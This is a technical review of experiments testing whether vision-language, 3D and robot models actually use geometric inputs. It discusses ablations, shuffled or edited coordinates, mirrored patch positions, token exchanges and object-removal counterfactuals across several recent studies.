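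The small average change on VSI-Bench also combines larger changes in opposite directions. Ordinary fusion raised scores by 1.8 points on absolute distance, 2.9 on relative direction and 3.6 on route planning, but lowered them by 3.6 on the order in which objects appear in the video, which is more about time than space. Since the model with geometry did better on several spatial tasks, the average alone doesn't show that it ignored the geometry.

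The version without geometry is most useful as a check on comparisons with published scores. GeoSR scored 66.1% on DSR-Bench, 7.2 points higher than GSM, an earlier model with the same kind of geometry branch. Zhang and colleagues' own model without geometry scored 64.0%, which is 5.1 points higher than GSM's 58.9%, so 5.1 of the 7.2 points required no geometry.

### Masking the image during training

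To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues make the image less useful during training. They zero 80% of the image tokens in about half the training examples. In static scenes they choose the tokens at random. In moving scenes they choose tokens at the places whose geometry features receive the most attention for the question, so that the model has to get that information from the geometry branch. At test time, the model receives every image token.

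GeoSR's gated fusion computes a weight α between 0 and 1 for each token and dimension, and combines normalised image features V and geometry features G as

F = αV + (1 − α)G.

Masking raised the scores of the model with gated fusion by 1.0 point on static scenes and 1.2 on moving ones, but lowered those of the model without a geometry branch by 0.2 and 5.9 points. This suggests that the geometry branch supplied some of what the masked tokens would have provided during training. It is also evidence against masking being simply good regularisation, which should have helped the model without geometry too.

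However, the branch may have supplied something other than geometry. The reconstruction model computes its features from the complete, unmasked frames, so they can also encode what objects look like. A model could learn to use these features in place of the missing parts of the image. It could also use them during training and then return to the image tokens at test time, when none are missing.

The paper doesn't alter the geometry in the trained models, so GeoSR's higher scores don't show that it uses geometry more. A direct test would swap geometry features between scenes in both GeoSR and the model with ordinary fusion. If GeoSR relies more on the scene's geometry, the swap should lower its accuracy more than the other model's.

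### Adding 3D positions to image tokens

In *DK-VLM*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of giving a model the same geometry. They trained each version of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same tenth of their training data and tested it on VSI-Bench. A reconstruction model estimated the 3D points and camera poses from the video frames.

| Version | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| No 3D input | 59.48 |
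| 3D position embeddings added at the input | 59.21 |
| 3D position embeddings added at five layers | 59.74 |
| Geometry in place of some of the usual position encoding, three layers | 45.98 |
| Geometry in place of some of the usual position encoding, five layers | 39.14 |
| Separate geometric attention, five layers (DK-VLM) | 62.78 |

Adding 3D position embeddings at the input is close to what Video-3D LLM and LLaVA-3D do. Here it changed the score by −0.27 points, and adding them at five layers changed it by +0.26. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs. The model may have ignored the embeddings, or it may have used them in place of visual cues that had worked equally well. Su and colleagues didn't remove the embeddings at test time, so we can't tell from the scores which happened. A model trained on all of the data might also have learned to use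 them better.

DK-VLM runs a second attention calculation alongside the ordinary one in five layers. In the second calculation, the displacement between two 3D points and the rotation between their cameras directly change how strongly the corresponding image tokens attend to each other. A learned gate mixes the two results. DK-VLM's score of 62.78 shows that the estimated geometry could help, so the added embeddings probably failed because of how the model received the geometry, not because of the quality of the estimates.

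The scores in the middle of the table are very low because replacing some of the pretrained model's usual position encoding disrupted its language ability. Su and colleagues found that the five-layer version produced garbled text and answers in the wrong format. A retrained model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the value of geometry, just as a finished model can when given an unfamiliar substitute.

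They also ran a control for the added parameters, using all of the training data. The full model scored 74.33, and the base model, fine-tuned on the same instruction data, scored 69.20. When they kept the geometric attention branch but replaced its transformations with ones that change nothing, the model scored 70.02. The branch without its geometric transformations thus accounts for only 0.82 of the 5.13-point gain, although the paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison either.

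In another test, they replaced the reconstruction model with four others without retraining DK-VLM, and the score fell by at most 1.34 points. This isn't a test-time ablation, because every replacement still reconstructed the same room. The small loss shows that DK-VLM tolerates differences between reconstruction models, but it doesn't show that DK-VLM can do without geometry.

### A robot policy trained with shuffled geometry

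Li, Sun and He (2026), in *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM*, trained one group of robot policies on correct geometry and another on shuffled geometry. They adapted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to three LIBERO tasks using 35 demonstrations per task. They froze the model's original weights and trained about 6.2 million additional parameters, matching that number across conditions to within 0.25%.

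In the layers of this model that keep a running summary of earlier tokens, a decay gate determines how quickly old content fades. In the main geometry condition, the gate receives six numbers, g, at each time step. They record how far the object and the goal have moved and turned since the previous step, how much time has passed, and whether an event boundary has occurred. The model adjusts the gate's value a as follows:

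a ← a + λ tanh(Wg + b).

The model learns the multiplier λ, starting from zero, so geometry has no effect at first, and training can leave it that way.

For the shuffled condition, Li and colleagues permuted the values of g among the time steps of each demonstration, so the policy trained on real values at the wrong moments. At test time, both this policy and the one trained on correct geometry received correct geometry. Other conditions supplied the same six numbers as part of the input tokens, supplied richer information about relative positions, or gave the gate a clock signal. The baseline received the camera images, the instruction, the arm's own state and its previous actions, but no other information about the object or goal.

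They trained each condition with three seeds and tested each policy on 30 new starting positions, ten per task.

| Training condition | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, shuffled geometry | 13 | 8 | 12 | 33 |
| Tokens, relative positions | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Gate, correct geometry | 11 | 10 | 5 | 26 |
| Tokens, same six numbers | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| No object or goal geometry | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
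| Gate, clock signal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There were 22 successes without geometry, 26 with geometry and 33 with shuffled geometry. Because of the shuffled result, the increase from 22 to 26 can't be attributed to correct timing. The shuffled values may have acted as regularisation, as Li and colleagues suggest, or the differences may be due to chance.

The difference between the two policies may be due to chance. Across 90 pairs of runs with matched starting positions, only the correct-geometry policy succeeded in 12 pairs and only the shuffled-geometry policy in 19, a difference (correct minus shuffled) of −7.8 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval from about −20 to +4 points. But the difference varied widely across the three seeds, at −6.7, +6.7 and −23.3 points. An interval based on those three values runs from about −45 to +30 points, so the results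 neither establish that shuffling helps nor rule out a large benefit from correct geometry.

The result also depends heavily on task 8, where the shuffled policies succeeded six times and the correct-geometry policies never did. This task accounts for six of the shuffled policies' seven additional successes. Without it, the difference narrows to −1.7 points.

In the clock condition, training with seed 0 didn't converge and the policy never succeeded, which distorts the average. With that seed excluded from both conditions, the clock policies succeeded 10 times out of 60 and the baseline 15 times, a much smaller gap than the overall 10 against 22.

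None of these comparisons shows whether the trained policies use their geometry input. Li and colleagues write that "inference-time reliance on geometry remains untested" and propose switching off the gate's geometry input at test time. If that changed nothing, both policies had probably learned not to use the input, and the difference between them would have little to do with geometry at test time.

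### Changing the coordinates and moving the object

In the first of two further robustness tests, Li and colleagues rotated the coordinate system without moving anything in the scene, and converted the policy's movements back before the simulator carried them out. They tested earlier policies that had no camera images on ten starting positions from the training data.

| Successes out of 10 | No rotation | 45° | 90° |
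|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative coordinates | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The policy with absolute coordinates clearly depended on them, which is unsurprising because it had no images. The result for relative coordinates follows from algebra. If T_hand and T_object are the poses of the robot's hand and the object, and G is the rotation of the coordinate system, then

(G T_hand)⁻¹(G T_object) = T_hand⁻¹ T_object.

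The rotation cancels, so the policy receives the same input at every angle and should act the same way. The test confirms that the software handles coordinates correctly, but it doesn't show that the policy has learned anything general about space.

The second test moved the object itself by 5 or 10 cm. It used the seed-0 policies with camera images, on two of the three tasks.

| Successes out of 20 | Not moved | 5 cm | 10 cm |
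|---|---|---|---|
| No object or goal geometry | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens, relative positions | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate, correct geometry | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate, shuffled geometry | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The gate policies' failure is weak evidence about whether they use geometry. Their six numbers measure how far things move between time steps, so they don't include the object's new starting position. The policy with relative positions is more informative because its input included the object's new location. It still succeeded only once at 5 cm. It may have ignored that input, or used it but failed to adjust its movements to an unfamiliar layout.

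Li and colleagues ran this test on a different computer and repeated the unmoved condition there. In that repeat, the shuffled policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 for the same seed and tasks in the main experiment. This difference of six successes between machines is almost as large as the difference of seven between correct and shuffled geometry over 90 trials in the main experiment.

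*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found a much larger effect when real robots had to cope with changed positions. It compared policies that received the robot's physical state, such as the position of its arm, with policies that used only cameras. Without the state input, the average success rate rose from 0% to 85% in tests of new heights and from 6% to 64% in tests of new horizontal positions. The paper attributes this to policies relying too heavily on the state input and overfitting to the movements in their training data. This is another candidate for the top-right cell of the first table, which covers position inputs that a model uses but that make it worse in new situations.

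### Gains that remain without the geometry

The S-Mind model's answers depend on its spatial tokens, but it also performs well without them. Fu and colleagues withheld all of these tokens from the trained model, leaving its weights unchanged, and compared average accuracy on four benchmarks. The last column shows models they gave the same type of training on the same written reasoning, but without spatial tokens or geometric supervision.

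| Average accuracy (%) | With spatial tokens | Tokens withheld | Loss | Trained without tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 66.92 | 64.05 | 2.87 | 62.74 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.83 | 70.46 | 2.37 | 65.08 |

After reinforcement learning, removing the spatial tokens lowered the model's accuracy (95% interval: 1.34 to 3.39 points), so the model uses them. Without the tokens, it was still 5.28 points more accurate than the best competing method that Fu and colleagues trained on the same base model. They conclude that training with spatial tokens built spatial ability into the model's ordinary weights.

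S-Mind kept much more of its lead without the tokens after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 4.18 points ahead of the model trained without tokens, and withholding the tokens removed 69% of that lead. After reinforcement learning, it was 7.75 points ahead, and withholding them removed 31%.

The loss also varied between benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, withholding the tokens lowered accuracy by 6.00 points on BLINK's spatial questions, 2.19 on MindCube-Tiny and 0.07 on ViewSpatial. On ViewSpatial, S-Mind was 6.4 points more accurate than the model trained without tokens, so it kept nearly all of that gain when the tokens were withheld.

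Other features of the training may explain part of the remaining gain. Before fine-tuning, S-Mind learned to predict 3D points and camera poses for 16,292 sets of images, and this stage also adjusted the language model. When Fu and colleagues dropped the geometric objectives from fine-tuning but kept this earlier training, average accuracy was 65.54%, 2.80 points above the model trained without tokens. Most of the fine-tuned model's gain may therefore come from the earlier stage.

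A comparison model with the same earlier training but targets from the wrong scenes would show whether correct geometry was responsible. Fu and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

The capsule classifier raises the same question more sharply, because it kept 91% of its gain with both added channels zeroed. Yang and colleagues propose that the channels changed what the network learned in its later layers. But in the first layer of the trained network, the weights for the two channels were about 63 and 82 times smaller in total size than those for the colour channels. An input can shape training and then lose its influence, but we would also expect such small weights if the channels had never mattered much.

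The gain is uncertain. It appeared in five of six seeds (p = 0.094). When Yang and colleagues retrained the models on another computer system, the average gain was similar, but the added channels helped in only three of six seeds. On a different network, ResNet-18, the channels lowered the average AUC by 0.017.

The results from the retrained models also make it less likely that the blood map is the cause. A network trained with only the light map scored 0.747, the same as the network trained with both maps, while one trained with only the blood map scored 0.733. Training more networks with maps taken from the wrong frames would help separate the effect of the maps' content from the effect of adding two inputs.

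## Altering the geometry so that the correct answer changes

Shuffling or zeroing geometry can show that a model does worse without correct values, but that can happen for many reasons. A directed edit is a better test because it makes a different answer correct. If a chair is to the left of a table and the experimenter swaps their coordinates, a model that uses the coordinates should now say the chair is to the right. A model that is merely disrupted by the edit might say "behind", give a garbled reply or choose the same option every time, but it is unlikely to give the newly correct answer across many questions.

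### Counting where the answers go

The experimenter starts with questions that the model answers correctly before the edit. Let t be the share of answers that move to the newly correct option after the edit, and o the share that move to anything else, including unreadable replies. The remaining answers stay the same. Accuracy scored with the old answer key can't separate t from o. A model with t = 70% and o = 0 loses 70 points of accuracy, as does a model with t = 0 and o = 70%, but only the first model's changed answers match the edited geometry.

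Some answers will reach the newly correct option by accident. If there are k options and damage scatters the changed answers evenly over the k − 1 alternatives, the newly correct option receives as many as each of the others, or o/(k − 2). The directed effect is therefore about

t − o/(k − 2).

With four options, t = 60% and o = 10%, scatter accounts for about 5 of the 60 points. With only two options, any changed answer is the newly correct one, so this calculation is impossible and the experimenter needs other controls.

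Damage may also bias the model towards one answer. A model that defaults to "left" will appear to follow every edit that changes the correct answer from "right" to "left", so the experimenter should make edits in both directions and count the results separately.

### An example with coordinates

Suppose the question is where the chair is relative to the table, as seen from the camera, and the options are left, right, in front and behind. Each object's position has two coordinates, the distance to the right of the camera and the distance in front of it, in metres.

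| Edit | Chair | Table | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 3.0) | (0.5, 3.0) | Left |
| Swap the two objects | (0.5, 3.0) | (−0.5, 3.0) | Right |
| Turn the pair a quarter turn | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3.5) | In front |
| Move both 1 m to the right | (0.5, 3.0) | (1.5, 3.0) | Left |

The last edit should leave the answer unchanged. It moves each object by 1 m, as far as the swap does, so it measures how often a disturbance of that size changes answers when it shouldn't. It also puts the chair in the same place as the swap. A model that uses only the chair's side of the camera would answer "right" both times, and would be wrong only on the last edit. The rotated coordinate system in the robot experiments of the previous section was another edit that should change nothing.

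In a model such as Video-3D LLM, the experimenter would add the same displacement to the coordinates of every patch that shows the chair. This moves the chair without changing its shape.

The correct answer can be unclear when an edit places an object near the boundary between two answers. *FlowBench* (2026) moves objects in simulated rooms and asks whether an object is to the left or right of another, the landmark. To keep the answer clear, it requires the object to move at least 36 pixels across the image, from at least 12 pixels on one side of the landmark to at least 12 pixels on the other. About a fifth of the moves are meant to leave the answer unchanged. These can be smaller than the others, so they are a less demanding control than edits of equal size would be.

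### Mirroring the encoder's positions

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column numbers of the image patches in the vision encoder without changing any pixels. In a grid W patches wide, column w became column W − 1 − w. If the model takes left and right from these numbers, it should answer as if the photograph had been flipped left to right.

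On 383 left-or-right questions from CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers after the edit matched its answers for the flipped photographs 93.2% of the time, compared with 8.6% without the edit. Because the questions have only two options, the 93.2% includes any answers that changed because the edit damaged the model's processing. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the edit changed every correct "right" to "left" but only 62.2% of the correct "left" answers to "right", so part of the edit's apparent success came from the model defaulting to "left".

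The result is clearer on What'sUp because each question has four options. The table covers left-or-right questions that each model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph.

| Model | Moved to the opposite side (%) | Moved to "on" or "under" (%) | Directed effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.3 | 17.7 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 27.9 | 58 |
| InternVL3-2B | 94.9 | 4.1 | 93 |
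| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.6 | 8.9 | 86 |

The last column shows the result of the formula above. In all four models, far more answers moved to the opposite side than scatter would explain, but the edit also did some damage, especially in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the same model's row numbers instead, which shouldn't affect left and right, 118 of its 206 answers changed. Of these, 111 changed to "on" or "under" and only 7 to the opposite side, so the edit disrupted the model's answers without reversing left and right. The number of changed answers alone therefore doesn't show that the model needs vertical positions to tell left from right.

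Randomly permuting the columns provides another control. In the Qwen models, only 3–39% of the answers that changed went to the opposite side, mostly below the one-third expected if the changed answers were spread evenly. On CV-Bench, permutations that reversed the order of the two objects changed answers more often than those that preserved it, by 19–31 percentage points. The order-preserving permutations still changed 17–44% of answers, so damage is common even when the correct answer stays the same.

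Mirroring the language model's column indices changed at most 1.5% of the What'sUp answers. This is weak evidence for Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model uses the column index only in its slowest rotary channels. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changed no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree. The test was stronger in InternVL3-2B, where the angles changed by 0.32 radians on average and the answers still hardly changed.

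### When the picture contradicts the geometry

Editing one channel usually makes it disagree with another. If the experimenter swaps the coordinates of the chair and table but leaves the photograph alone, the coordinates put the chair on the right while the photograph still shows it on the left. Each channel then supports a different answer, so there is no longer a single correct one.

If the model answers "right", it has used the coordinates and given them more weight than the picture. If it answers "in front", the contradiction has probably disrupted it. "Left" is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may ignore the coordinates, or it may use them but give the picture more weight. A rise in the probability of "right" would show that the coordinates have some influence.

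The comparison is more informative with four conditions: the original scene, a scene with both channels edited, and two scenes with only one channel edited. When both channels are edited, the picture and coordinates agree, so this condition tests whether the model can answer questions about the new arrangement at all. *Error-Driven Scene Editing for 3D Grounding in Large Language Models* (2025) creates consistent scenes of this kind by replacing another object with a copy of the target and changing only one property of the copy, such as its colour or rotation. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips whole photographs, updates the answer, and keeps only the pairs where the model answers correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph.

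GeoReader's shuffled poses also contradicted its photographs. Comparing each wrong answer with the one the shuffled poses implied would turn that experiment into a directed test. If the two usually matched, the model must have used the shuffled poses.

A model's choice between conflicting channels may also reflect a general preference for one of them. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either the picture or the caption. Models often favoured one source regardless of which they had to report, and different models favoured different sources. A model that follows the photograph when the coordinates disagree with it might also do so when any other input disagrees.

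Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, found that a model can encode the correct geometry and still give an answer that contradicts it. They rendered scenes with two objects and asked which was closer to the camera. Closer objects usually appear lower in a picture, so in 500 of the scenes they placed the closer one higher. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 42.8% of these scenes, compared with 94.4% when height and apparent size agreed with depth. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right in only 7.4%. Guessing would score 50%, and the model had not been altered internally, so LLaVA-OneVision must have been following the misleading height.

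Yet a probe could read the correct depth order from Qwen's image tokens in 99.0% of the same scenes. Zou and Marttinen then strengthened this signal by moving the two objects' token vectors farther apart along the probe's direction, keeping the order the probe had already read. Qwen's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. Moving the vectors along random directions left accuracy at 41.5%, and reversing the original edit shifted answers the other way, as we'd expect if the probe's direction represents depth.

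The same edit raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy by only 3.6 points, and on real photographs it lowered the accuracy of both Gemma models tested. Giving Qwen a predicted depth map as an extra input helped much less than the internal edit, raising accuracy to 51.8% in the scenes with misleading height but lowering it from 94.4% to 88.8% in the ordinary ones. If a model doesn't follow an edited geometry channel, the information may therefore have reached its internal states but had too little influence on the answer.

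### Exchanging strips of image tokens

An experimenter can also make a directed edit inside the model, using vectors the model computed for a different picture. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the *Dual Mechanisms* paper mentioned earlier, does this with simple images of three coloured squares in a row or column.

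Suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. In a second image, the order is blue, green, red. The researchers replaced the image tokens on the first image's left side with those from the second image's right side, which also shows red. They replaced the tokens on the first image's right side with those from the second image's left side, which also shows blue. Each side of the first image keeps its original colour, but its vectors now contain position information from the opposite side. If the model uses that information, its answer should change from "red" to "blue".

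In Qwen2-VL-7B, exchanging only the four tokens of each square did not reliably switch the answer. The answer did switch when the exchange included a whole strip of the image, four tokens wide, containing the square and the background above and below it. This is part of the evidence that background tokens also contain position information.

The paper tested five models and describes similar behaviour in all of them, but its appendix shows important differences.

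| Model | Effect of exchanging strips |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B and 2B | Switches the answer |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No effect at the language model's input, but switches the answer from layer 1 onward |
| Gemma-3-4B | Switches the answer for horizontal rows but not for vertical columns, when made at the input |
| Pixtral-12B | Switches the answer only in layers 8–17 |

Qwen3-VL's result reflects the fact that it adds image features after the input, and an exchange at the input doesn't change those features. Pixtral seems to work out the order of the squares inside its language model, with little help from the vision encoder. It is also much less accurate than the other models on these questions.

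Cui, Prakash and colleagues then removed the position information from the image tokens. They replaced each object's tokens with tokens from an image showing only that object, in the centre, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after. They report chance accuracy as 0.33.

| Model | Squares | Coloured shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
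| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

They interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign that the language model can partly replace the missing information. This is plausible because the tokens still arrive in their original order, but the accuracies alone don't establish it. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy of 0.19 is below chance, which suggests damage, and Pixtral's accuracy on shapes rose by 23 points.

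A second exchange gives better evidence. With the encoder's position information removed, exchanging just the squares' tokens did switch Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but only in layers 11–20 of the language model. By those layers, the language model must have computed the order itself and stored it in those tokens.

The researchers also strengthened the position signal in photographs by adding to every image token the directions their probes had learned. They report that this corrected 40.2% of Gemma's errors on questions about spatial relations and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. These figures are upper bounds, because they use whichever strength worked best for each question. With one strength for all questions, the edit corrected 26.8% and 42.6%, compared with 7.7% and 13.1% for random directions.

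### Editing the scene itself

Both of those studies tested positions within an image. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, edited 3D rooms. Their benchmark, UNICORNS, has 11,387 questions about 557 scanned rooms, and the right kind of response depends on the evidence in the scan:

- If the evidence settles the question, the model should answer directly.
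- If the question is ambiguous, such as "Where is the window?" in a room with two, it should ask which one or list both.
- If the scan doesn't show the answer, such as what is inside a closed cupboard, it should say that it can't tell.
- If the question contains a false claim, such as the colour of a lamp that isn't there, it should correct the claim.

Three language models judge each response. A response passes if at least two of them find that it is the right kind of response and makes no unsupported claim about the room. "Challenge" questions are those in the last three groups.

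The researchers compared three ways of training SceneCOT, a 3D model that reasons about specific objects before it answers. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. The second added GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The third, their own method HORN, adds a reward for choosing the right kind of response and continues to train the model on ordinary questions.

They then edited the rooms while keeping the questions the same. Moving a lamp from above a table to below it reversed the correct answer. When they removed one of two chairs, the correct response changed from asking which chair the user meant to giving the remaining chair's colour. Real-3DQA also changed the correct answer, but it rotated the viewpoint by rewriting the description of the observer instead of editing the room.

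| Training of SceneCOT | Challenge, with scene (%) | Challenge, text only (%) | Right before and after the edit (%) | Right after, if right before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.6 | 32.65 | 41.76 | 66.67 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 32.78 | 61.54 | 87.50 |
| HORN | 75.1 | 33.16 | 70.33 | 92.75 |

The last column is close to the share t defined above. When HORN answered correctly before an edit, it gave the newly correct answer afterward 92.75% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining answers stayed the same and how many changed to something else. It also includes no edits that should leave the answer unchanged, such as moving an object that the question doesn't mention.

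The number of edited pairs is uncertain. The paper gives it as 1,820, but all 18 accuracies in its results for the paired edits correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 91, which is exactly a twentieth of 1,820. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had scored 1,820 separate pairs. If there were only 91, HORN's lead over GRPO in getting both versions right would be eight pairs, which could be chance if the two models' results differed on 18 or more pairs. Its lead over fine-tuning would be 26 pairs, still too many to be chance.

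The text-only results are strong evidence that all three models depend on the scene. Removing it lowered their scores on the Challenge questions by 36 to 42 points and reduced HORN's advantage over GRPO from 5.1 points to 0.4. About a third of the responses still passed, perhaps because the wording of some questions gives away the right response. For example, the wording alone shows that a question about the inside of the building next door can't be answered from the scan.

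But the scene contains much more than geometry. Most of the Challenge questions depend on which objects are present, how many there are, what colour they are, or what the scan covers. Only two of the eight categories are directly about spatial relations or size, and neither requires much precision. A model can use general knowledge to work out that a refrigerator won't fit inside a microwave, and SceneCOT got 99.49% of the size questions right before any training on UNICORNS. Its accuracy on false spatial relations rose from 8.67% to 98.98% with HORN, but a model can tell that a lamp is above a table from their rough positions.

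To test whether a model uses precise geometry, the experimenter could move one object past another in steps of 10 cm and record where the model's answer changes. A model with accurate positions should switch from "left" to "right" close to the point where the objects are level, while one with only a rough layout would switch gradually or in the wrong place.

### Removing an object from the road

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write a reason for a manoeuvre and then plan the car's path. For example, if a model wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck, the researchers removed the truck from every camera frame, including its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 104 to 164 objects per model, across three models.

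The measure is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. Models differ in how strongly they react to any change, so the researchers divide this distance by the one produced by blanking the cameras. A response of 20% means the edit moved the path a fifth as far as blanking did. This makes models easier to compare, but a blank camera is an unfamiliar input. If blanking causes erratic driving, the responses to all other edits will look small by comparison.

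After the edit, no model's written reasons treated the removed object as present, so the reasons did change with the image. The paths didn't always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from moving right to moving left, but its path stayed almost the same. These object-removal results are qualitative. The percentages in the paper come from a separate experiment that edited the written reasons, in which reversing or replacing the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 14–19% as far as blanking the cameras did.

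This experiment tests whether driving models respond to visual evidence in general. Removing a truck changes what is on the road as well as where things are, so a model could respond correctly by recognising trucks without judging their positions accurately. The distance between two paths also has no direction, so a swerve the wrong way would count as a response. An experimenter could test whether the model uses geometry by moving the truck from the left side of the lane to the right and measuring whether the path shifts to the left.
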